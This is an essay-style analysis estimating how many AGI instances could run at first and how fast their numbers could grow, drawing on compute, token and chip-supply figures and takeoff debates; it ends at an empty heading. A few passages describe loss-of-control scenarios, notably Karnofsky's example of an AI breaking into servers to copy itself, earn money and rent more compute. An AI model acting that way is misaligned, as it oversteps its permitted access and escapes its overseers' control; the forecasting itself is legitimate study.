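# Gradual and sudden pathways to a world with very many AGI systems, and the role of an intelligence explosion

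## What it means for the number of AGI systems to grow gradually or suddenly

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as a skilled human. Because it would be software, its owner could copy it onto every suitable computer they could afford. Many people who study AGI therefore expect the first one to have millions of copies before long, then perhaps billions, then perhaps trillions. A trillion would be more than a hundred for every person alive. People disagree about how long this growth would take. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to rise, and AGI might spread at a similar pace. The number of AGI systems might also grow from millions to trillions in a year or two, if AI systems were by then doing the research that improves AI.

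It is uncertain when to start counting AGI systems, because definitions of AGI differ. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions in current use. One includes any system that does most economically valuable work at human level, while another requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The stricter the definition, the later the count starts, and by then the world will probably have more chips on which to run copies.

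### What there is to count

A developer trains an AI system by having chips work through a large body of data and adjust billions of numerical settings until the system performs well. The finished settings are the model. To use it, someone loads it onto chips and runs it, and each running process is an instance, or copy. Compute is the calculation that chips do, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The developer uses training compute once, to create the model, and inference compute for as long as each instance runs. Training a second AGI from scratch might therefore cost as much as training the first, while running a second instance of an existing model costs only the chips and electricity it uses.

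The number of AGIs depends on whether one counts models, instances or labour. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay on the years just after AGI, estimates that the world's chips in 2027 could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent researchers. A developer could instead, somewhat less efficiently, run one million copies at about a hundred times human speed. That second arrangement might involve one model, a million instances, and the labour of about a hundred million human researchers.

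The last of these counts is in human-equivalent workers, where one worker is the amount of AI activity that produces as much as one person working full time. Converting instances into workers requires assumptions about speed, hours and quality. Situational Awareness supposes that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one), so an instance that produces 1,000 a minute would count as ten people. An instance that never stops works 168 hours a week against a person's 40, so it counts as about four workers even at human speed. But an instance may count as less than one worker if someone has to check its work and redo half of it.

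Speed and number are not obviously interchangeable either. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson defends economists' habit of combining the number of workers, their hours and their speed of thought into one quantity of labour. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and that a hundred times as many people do not achieve what a hundred times as many years would. Yudkowsky seems right about work that must be done in sequence, such as a long proof, but Hanson's single quantity is adequate for tasks that are easy to divide, such as answering customers.

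Counts of AI agents can also mean very little. In January 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention for having more than a million members. Sarma and colleagues recount that security researchers then found exposed databases and activity that humans largely directed. The number of accounts therefore did not match the number of independent workers, let alone the number of AGIs.

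### Twenty doublings

Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so growing from a million AGI systems to a billion takes about ten doublings, and growing from a billion to a trillion takes about ten more. If each doubling takes a constant time *d*, growing from *N*₀ to *N* takes *d* × log₂(*N*/*N*₀).

| Time per doubling | From a million to a billion | From a million to a trillion |
|---|---|---|
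| One year | 10 years | 20 years |
| Four months | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months |
| One month | 10 months | 20 months |
| Six hours | 2½ days | 5 days |

With steady doubling, most of the growth comes at the end. Half of the trillion systems are added in the last doubling. Halfway through the period, only a billion systems are running, which is 0.1 percent of the eventual population.

The doubling time could also shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The first ten doublings then take about four and a half years, and the next ten take less than six months. The population grows rather gradually to a billion and then very suddenly to a trillion, even though the same rule applies throughout.

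### Three senses of "sudden"

Growth in the number of AGI systems can be called sudden because it takes little calendar time, because it breaks from the previous trend, or because it surprises people outside the companies that build AI. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from switching between these meanings. The most useful one here is calendar time, measured by how long the world takes to go from millions of systems to billions and trillions.

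The philosopher Nick Bostrom also used calendar time in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to describe "takeoff", roughly the passage of AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom's scale measures influence rather than numbers, but one can apply it to the table above. A doubling every year barely counts as slow, a doubling every four months or every month is moderate, and only the six-hour doubling is fast. Chip factories can't be built in five days, so a population could grow at that rate only if the chips already existed, or if new software suddenly let each chip run far more copies.

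Growth can be fast and still be continuous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the researcher Tom Davidson's model, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though its height barely changes from one millimetre to the next. Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

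The best-known test of whether takeoff is gradual or sudden comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff means growth about six times as fast as today's. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse AGI will be easier to build than a full one, so somebody will build it first, and it would already transform the economy.

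*A slow takeoff might still look fast* calculates how fast growth can be under the test for a slow takeoff. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is set at 1, AI output is about 0.01 four years before AI catches up, and the total is 1.01. When AI catches up, the total is 2, which is almost a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest. One year later AI output is 3 and the total is 4, the first doubling within a single year. This counts as a slow takeoff because the four-year doubling came first. If the number of systems rose in step with their output, it would grow from a million to a trillion in about twelve and a half years. Because a "slow" takeoff can be this fast, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*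 recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world increases. Christiano's test concerns impact. The number of running systems is a third quantity. It can rise while ability stays flat if the world buys more chips, and it can fall while ability rises if the better model needs more chips per copy.

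Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano, in their 2021 discussion, was that a technology's effects can come as a surprise even though almost everything has a precursor. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was nearly critical. But a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may have less than 10 percent of the effect. His main example is the chimpanzee, whose brain is very similar to ours but whose impact is far smaller. He expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, in which case Christiano's measure would give no warning. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers aim for it directly and so should increase it more steadily. One evolutionary episode seems like weak evidence for either forecast. For the number of AGI systems, at least, gradual growth is easier to defend than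 sudden growth, because every instance needs chips and factories make them at a limited rate. A jump in software efficiency could still make the number grow suddenly.

Outsiders might also be surprised because companies use their newest systems internally first, where outsiders can't see them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could take over much of AI research before anyone outside noticed. The number of AGI instances inside one company could double at a steady rate for two years, and the public could learn of all that growth at once.

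### Good's argument and the debate it started

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a runaway process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's idea back to a 1959 paper and notes that Turing in 1951 already expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long.

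Good's argument describes a feedback loop but doesn't specify how fast it runs. A machine that needed fifty years to design a slightly better one would satisfy his premises, and so would a series of machines in which each improvement was smaller than the last. The argument also doesn't require more than one machine at a time. In contrast, Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus mainly on software because a developer can run an improved program on existing chips almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

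Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the loop would run away, first on a blog in 2008 and again in person in 2011. They agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not appear within a century. Their disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

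Yudkowsky's case begins with the observation that, so far in history, whatever does the improving has mostly stayed the same while it improved other things. Evolution produced cats, but cats did not change how evolution works. Scientists transformed the world with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be both the improver and the thing improved, and past some threshold of ability, each gain would make the next one easier to find.

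Hanson asked why the same had not happened with tools. Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the first computer mouse to the public in 1968, tried to build tools that would help it build better tools, but it never advanced far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the effect depends on how much of a team's performance the tool accounts for. If it accounts for 5 percent, making the tool 50 percent better improves the team's performance by 2.5 percent, probably too little to drive another round of improvement. If it accounts for half, the team's performance improves by 25 percent. Engelbart could speed up the typing, but he could not improve the brains that did the thinking.

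Hanson preferred to reason from the record of economic growth. He pointed out that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has accelerated greatly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Most tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, which makes it hard for one team to outpace everyone else.

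Hanson's own forecast was still fast. He expected software emulations of human brains to arrive before hand-coded AI. Once an emulation cost well below the wage of the worker it could replace, the leading project would start selling copies. Its nearest rival would probably be at most about a year behind, and customers and regulators would take months or years to adjust. Yudkowsky understood him to be predicting an economy that doubles every month, and objected that this was too slow for a self-improving AI. If the number of copies grew as fast as such an economy, a million would become a trillion in twenty months. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one AI would far outpace all the others, so someone who fully agrees with Hanson can still expect an enormous population within a few years of the first copy.

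### Large numbers without an explosion

The number of AGI instances that the world can run would keep doubling even if AI research never sped up. This only requires that manufacturers keep adding chips and engineers keep finding ways to run a model of given ability with less compute, both at about today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all of the research at a company, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply its automated research workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, about a third of the doublings needed to go from a million to a trillion.

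An intelligence explosion would shorten the time it takes the number of AGI systems to double, so it would mainly affect when and how fast the population reaches a billion or a trillion. It could also determine whether the population ever reaches a trillion, if chips, electricity or demand would otherwise limit it to, say, ten billion and advances made by AI raised that limit. An explosion would not guarantee large numbers, since a developer could use every gain to make a few systems more capable.

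A global catastrophe or a deliberate halt could prevent the world from reaching a trillion AGI systems, however fast their number would otherwise double. A war that destroyed the chip factories would cut off the supply of new hardware, and an enforced ban on training AGI could prevent the first instance from ever running. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would raise the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, which at the extreme could lead to human extinction. Someone who thinks an explosion is likely therefore has reason to expect a trillion systems sooner, but also to consider a catastrophe more likely before then. Even after such a catastrophe, AI systems that had escaped human control might keep multiplying.

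## How many copies could run when the first AGI exists

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first AGI will probably own enough chips to run a great many copies as soon as training ends. Estimates for a single company range from about a hundred thousand human-equivalent workers to a few hundred million. Much of that range comes from disagreement about how much compute an AI system needs to do one person's work.

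### Why training costs so much more than running

To produce one token, chips perform about two FLOP for each of the model's parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those count. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, because the chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. But most of the difference between training a model and running one copy comes from the number of tokens. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer devrandom. A copy working at ten tokens a second, roughly the speed of human thought, would take about 47,500 years to process that many.

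Call the number of active parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D*, and each copy's speed in tokens per second *s*. Then:

- training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*
- compute to run one copy for one second ≈ 2 × *N* × *s*
- running time that the training compute would pay for ≈ 3 × *D* ÷ *s* seconds

The size of the model cancels out. With as much training data as Llama 3 and a speed of ten tokens a second, the compute that trained the model could run one copy for 4.5 trillion seconds, or about 143,000 years. The same compute could run about 143,000 copies for a year each.

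The number of copies that a model's training compute could run rises as models grow, because larger models need more data. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), cites the finding that developers should double the training data whenever they double the size of the model. A model 100 times as large then takes 10,000 times as much compute to train but only 100 times as much to run, so its training compute could run 100 times as many copies. Barak also points out that developers have already used most of the available text, so this pattern may not continue.

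A compute overhang exists if there are already enough chips to run many copies of a powerful AI system when someone develops its software. devrandom estimates the size of the overhang from hardware. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 24,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and one H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second running the 70-billion-parameter version. At 40 tokens a second per copy, each chip can run about 50 copies and the whole cluster can run about 1.2 million.

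This estimate assumes that an AGI would have the same ratio of training to running compute as Llama 3. In support, devrandom calculates that a child takes in about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits in twenty years, mostly through the eyes, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits in Llama 3's training data. The comparison is loose because most of what the eye takes in is repetitive, but it gives some reason to doubt that an AGI could learn from far less data than current models do.

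### Dividing training compute by running compute

Holden Karnofsky made one of the best-known estimates in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AGI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

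Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute that AGI requires partly by comparison with the human brain. However, he assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that the training run is about ten times larger than the report projects will be available in 2036. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second instead, the same training compute would run about 30 million copies for a year.

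The result changes much more if AGI needs less compute to train. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as large as the largest in 2025, is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's. But current models also use much less compute per copy than he assumed. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so a copy working at ten tokens a second would use 1 to 6 trillion FLOP per second. The last row of this table uses 2 trillion.

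| Training compute (FLOP) | To run one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year | Copies for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million | 1.2 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 | 580,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹² | 8 million | 29 million |

The last column is the better guide to how many copies could run at once, because it reflects the rate at which the chips deliver compute and doesn't depend on an arbitrary unit like a year. If the chips took 100 days to train the model, they could run that many copies at once for as long as the owner kept them switched on. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can now take three months or more, so 100 days is realistic.

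The harder AGI is to train, the larger this method's estimate of the first population. Suppose an AGI could be trained as efficiently as a child learns, on twenty years' worth of experience at the speed of one copy. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running, so the training compute would run only sixty copies for a year. devrandom accepts that a new approach with smaller training clusters would reduce the overhang. But companies would still have the data centres they had built for other models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips for running models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day in 2025, enough for 1.2 million copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An easily trained AGI could therefore have a very large first population, and estimating it requires counting a company's chips directly.

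### Counting tokens

Epoch AI bases its estimate on those chips. It divides the number of tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimates daily tokens in two ways. The first starts from hardware. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s and used about 44 percent of them to run models. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, those chips could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second starts from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message was 4,000 tokens long and other software that calls the model added a quarter, the total was about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combines the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion. Google reported processing about 35 trillion tokens a day across its own models, so Epoch AI's estimate is at least plausible.

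The number of tokens in a person's working day is much harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and dividing 19 trillion by that gives 80 million workers. This assumes a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI's alternative uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. GPT-5 typically spends 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a working day is 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines both approaches to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

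The estimate of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 fails at no matter how long it runs. The estimate would be a count of AGIs only if a future model could do nearly all cognitive tasks at a similar cost.

Chan and colleagues make that assumption. They divide 10 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, which gives about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, they conclude that one company could run at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ today. They took their method from Epoch AI, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that either is right. The 500,000 figure is the average number of tokens that models produced in runs of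 up to eight hours on a test of AI research tasks, and a model might need many more to match a top researcher's day of work.

Situational Awareness forecasts a hundred million researchers, far more than 7 million, mainly because it counts only 100 tokens a minute as a person's work. Its forecast that companies will own tens of millions of AI chips by 2027 explains less of the difference. At the essay's rate, a hundred million people thinking day and night would produce about 14 trillion tokens a day, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone in 2025.

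The table applies each of these conversions to the same 19 trillion tokens a day.

| What counts as a working day | Tokens | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at Situational Awareness' rate, for eight hours | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Human thought at Epoch AI's rate | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Chan and colleagues' research tasks | 500,000 | 38 million |
| METR's software tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
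| METR's software tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The chips are the same in every row, but the top number is more than 160 times the bottom one. The rows based on tasks seem more trustworthy than those based on human thought, because they measure the compute a model uses to do a piece of work.

An older approach divides a company's compute by that of a human brain. Epoch AI also does this, using 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, and gets about 100,000 workers. (It says this is around 500 times fewer than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times 100,000.) Part of the difference arises because this calculation counts brains that run day and night. Counting eight-hour days would raise the number to about 350,000, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The rest arises because GPT-5 uses hundreds of times less compute per second than this estimate of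 the brain. Software may be able to do the brain's work with little compute, or GPT-5 may lack abilities that would take a lot of compute to add.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor tried several versions of both methods in *Counting AGIs*, a four-week project for a 2024 BlueDot Impact course. Most of their estimates of the first AGI population fall between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions. They compare adding a hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to nearly doubling the United States workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. With only tens of thousands, they argue, the world just after AGI would look almost unchanged.

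### Reasons the first population might be smaller

By Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, a person gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour. GPT-5 uses 3 to 33 times as many on an hour-long software task. A developer might reach AGI sooner by letting a smaller model reason for longer. This would reduce the number of copies that could run at first, both because the training run would be smaller and because each copy would use more tokens per task. A model's token use relative to a person's also depends on the work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so the same chips can replace many more translators than programmers.

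Barak argued in 2022 that AI systems cannot be cloned without limit because they have a physical footprint. A model of that time needed dozens of chips just to store its parameters, and he expected later models to need more. If each copy needed its own set of dozens of chips, OpenAI's roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents could run perhaps ten thousand copies.

But once a group of chips holds the parameters, it can serve many copies at once, as in devrandom's example of 50 on a single H100. The parameters therefore set the minimum hardware needed for the first copy but add little for each additional copy. However, each copy needs separate memory for its own work. Barak observes that an employer doesn't want a worker who is forever on their first day, and that in a standard model the computation needed to keep more text in view grows with the square of its length. An AGI that had to remember months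 of work might take up far more memory than a chatbot answering a question, so fewer copies would fit on each chip.

Long texts also leave chips idle while data loads from memory. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that chips running models use only 5 to 30 percent of their capacity. The first method does not adjust for it. If chips used 40 percent of their capacity in training but only 10 percent when running copies, every population in the first table would shrink by three quarters.

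An AI system that is right 95 percent of the time at each step has only a 36 percent chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. Barak proposes running the model many times and selecting the best answer, and he guesses that this would take 10 to 100 attempts in a workplace. That would reduce Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million workers to between 70,000 and 700,000. This adjustment is probably too pessimistic for recent models, because the tokens that GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks already include the model's own checking. It might still be right for work in which errors are expensive and hard to detect.

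Barak calculated that simulating a worker with a model of *X* trillion parameters would cost $10*X* to $100*X* an hour. He thought AGI would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters, so even the smallest such model would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour. At the upper end, he thought it was unlikely to replace people at scale. In contrast, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, on tasks it can do, does an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer would earn $50 to $100.

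Barak's price per parameter has proved surprisingly accurate. His formula gives $5 to $30 per million tokens for a model with as many active parameters as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5 (50 to 300 billion), and Epoch AI puts the actual price at $10. Models became much more capable without growing as large as he expected, though the abilities they still lack may require a much larger model. Barak observed that performance often rises only with the logarithm of size, so we should expect a virtual sixth-grader to be followed a year later by a virtual seventh-grader, not a virtual Einstein.

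Situational Awareness argues that the cost per token of the best models should stay in roughly the same range, because efficiency gains have so far offset growth in model size. Chan and colleagues' estimate depends on a similar assumption. But they also report that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to close that gap. The first system to close it may well be unusually expensive to run, since a developer who wants to be first has little reason to wait for running costs to fall.

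### When the first million would arrive at once

Split among a million workers, 19 trillion tokens a day is 19 million tokens each. A company with OpenAI's 2025 chips could run a million full-time workers as soon as it had an AGI, if a day's work took no more than 19 million tokens and each token took as much compute as one of GPT-5's. That token budget is more than twice the highest figure from METR's tasks and about 80 times the equivalent for a person's own thinking, so an AGI could be considerably less efficient than GPT-5 and the company could still start with a million copies. It could roughly double that number by stopping training and using the training chips to run copies.

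It would fall short if several of the problems above occurred together. If an AGI needed 8 million tokens for a day's work and each token took ten times as much compute as GPT-5's, the same chips could run about 240,000 workers, or 24,000 if each token took a hundred times as much.

The first AGI could also be a large group of weaker models that reach human level only by working together, a case devrandom raises as a way to reduce the overhang. OpenAI's 2025 chips could run about 22 million copies of GPT-5 at ten tokens a second. If each AGI needed 10,000 of those copies, the first population would be about 2,200 AGIs.

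A company might also choose to run fewer copies than it could. Running more would take chips away from paying customers and its own experiments, and a government might require the model to run only on a few secure servers. Karnofsky warns that a population kept small for these reasons might not stay small, because the rest of the world's chips would still be available to anyone who could buy, rent or hack into them. He imagines a single AI system breaking into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then earning money and renting more servers. It would be harder to enlarge the first population this way if it were small because AGI was expensive to run.

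Even if a million AGIs arrived on one day, the amount of useful work done might increase only modestly. The chips would have been running the previous model the day before, and if that model could already do 95 percent of the same tasks, the company would mostly be replacing near-AGIs with AGIs. The count would jump from zero to a million because the new model met someone's definition of AGI and the previous one didn't. The jump would matter most if the missing 5 percent had been holding up everything else, so that people had to supervise each copy of the previous model but not of the new one.

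No central estimate based on 2025 chips comes near a billion. Growing from Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers to a billion would take about seven doublings, and reaching a trillion would take about seventeen.

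## How the number would grow through more chips, cheaper running and adoption

Ordinary growth in computing could raise the number of AGI systems from ten million to a billion in roughly two to seven years, even if AI never contributed to AI research. This assumes that people would find enough work for the systems to do.

The number of systems that the world's chips can run at once is:

*number of systems* = *C* × *s* ÷ *c*

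Here *C* is the compute available for running AI, *s* is the share of it that goes to AGI work, and *c* is the compute that one system uses. Suppose the world has 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If half of them run models, at a tenth of their maximum speed, *C* is 10²¹ FLOP per second. Suppose also that a tenth of that compute goes to AGI work and that each system uses 10¹³ FLOP per second, a few times what a copy of GPT-5 uses when working at the speed of human thought. The chips can then run ten million systems.

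The growth factors multiply as well. If *C* grows by a factor of 2.5 in a year and *c* falls to a third, the chips can run 7.5 times as many systems. Raising *s* from 10 percent to 40 percent doubles the number of systems twice, but changes in *s* matter less in the long run because it can't exceed 100 percent.

The formula gives capacity, but owners won't run systems that nobody wants to pay for. The number running is therefore the smaller of capacity and the number people would pay for.

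### More chips

At the end of March 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20.2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch AI estimates that this total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. But it finds that the computing power that manufacturers add each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. If sales continue on this trend, growth in the total will also slow towards 2.5 times a year, because recent sales make up most of the total. This slowdown may already be happening, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth over the latest year at 2.6 times.

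Some of this growth comes from making more chips and some from making better ones. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. If designs stopped improving, growth would depend entirely on the output of chip factories, which take years to build.

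Memory also limits how many copies a chip can run, especially when each copy works with long texts. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that if all these chips ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, they could produce about 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only about 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens.

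At 35 tokens a second for each copy, roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable, the same chips could run about 570 million copies on short requests but only 14 million on long ones. However, memory has recently improved faster than computing speed. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to late 2026, the world's capacity for running agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

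Electricity may become a tighter limit. OpenAI's power capacity tripled annually in 2024 and 2025 while its computing power quadrupled, according to Epoch AI, so each watt supported about a third more computing every year. If that continued, growing computing power 2.5 times a year would require electricity supply to grow about 1.9 times a year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, roughly twice as much as New York City. Five years of such growth would bring them to about 250 gigawatts. Builders have kept up so far. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

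Money could also run short. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is quadrupling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. After four more years at that rate, Anthropic would be spending about $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of what the world economy now produces. Investors would fund that only if they expected enormous revenue, so supply can't grow faster than demand for long.

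Most of the world's AI chips don't belong to the companies most likely to build AGI. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI notes that the top AI developers use a minority of the total. If running an AGI were more profitable than the other chips' existing uses, the owners of those chips could rent them out for it, and *s* would rise within months. This one-time shift would be the fastest way to enlarge the population.

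### Cheaper tokens and cheaper tasks

Efficiency has improved about as quickly as the supply of chips has grown. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cost of running an AI model to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token.

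Estimates based on the price per token often show costs falling much faster. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. But many newer models use more tokens because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth and a model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of a task only halves.

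Gundlach and colleagues also found that the best available models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, because they grew larger and reasoned for longer. Matching the previous year's performance still became much cheaper. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on running the models.

Growth in the number of AGIs therefore depends on whether people keep using systems about as capable as the first AGI or switch to the newest ones. If everyone switches, and each generation needs three times as much compute per task as the last, *c* rises. If chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and a new generation arrives every year, the number of systems would fall by about a sixth each year.

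The price of a finished task is also hard to measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) constructs a price index for completed tasks, adjusted for model quality. Its central estimate is that the price has risen since April 2025, but the uncertainty runs from a yearly fall of roughly half to more than a doubling. The range is wide mainly because the index applies token counts from July and August 2026 to every earlier month. It also covers only 14 of the 87 models on its cost frontier. The estimate is too uncertain to count against the steep fall that Gundlach and colleagues found, or to show that the fall continued into 2026.

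Even reliable prices don't directly show how much compute a system needs, because they also fall when chips become cheaper or sellers compete harder. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They looked only at models that anyone can download and run, assuming that sellers of those models can't charge much more than their costs, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. This left an improvement of about 3 times a year. It is the best of their figures to use for *c*, because the growth of *C* already includes better chips.

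The price of a given score on the science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year among the highest-scoring models, compared with 1.7 among the lowest-scoring. If AGI followed the same pattern, its running costs would fall fastest soon after the first system appeared, before its developers had time to make it efficient.

### From ten million to a billion

The fast case in this table assumes that recent trends continue, so that each year the supply of chips grows 2.5 times and the compute per system falls to a third. In the slow case, shortages of money or power limit the growth in chips to 50 percent a year. Developers also use most of their efficiency gains to make systems more capable, so the compute per system falls by only a quarter a year. Both cases assume that a constant share of compute goes to AGI work.

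| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in compute for running AI | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Yearly fall in compute per system | to three quarters | to one third |
| Yearly growth in capacity | 2 times | 7.5 times |
| Capacity after one year | 20 million | 75 million |
| Capacity after two years | 40 million | 560 million |
| Time to a billion | 6.6 years | 2.3 years |
| Time to a trillion, if the trends last | 16.6 years | 5.7 years |

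The estimated times to reach a billion systems are more believable than the times to reach a trillion. In the fast case, reaching a trillion would require nearly 200 times as much computing power as at the start, and each system would have to run on about a five-hundredth of the compute it needed at the start. Nobody knows whether software can become that efficient without losing ability.

If the share of compute for AGI work quadrupled, the number of AGI systems would reach a billion about eight months earlier in the fast case and two years earlier in the slow one. If capacity for running agents kept growing at its recent rate of 4.6 times a year, and software efficiency also kept tripling each year, reaching a billion would take 21 months. If efficiency stopped improving and chips grew by 50 percent a year, it would take more than eleven years.

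Both cases assume that human researchers keep finding improvements, which is less certain in the slow case. Past efficiency gains came while AI companies were rapidly buying more chips, which researchers also use to run experiments. If the number of chips grew much more slowly, efficiency would probably improve more slowly too.

### Research effort without a software loop

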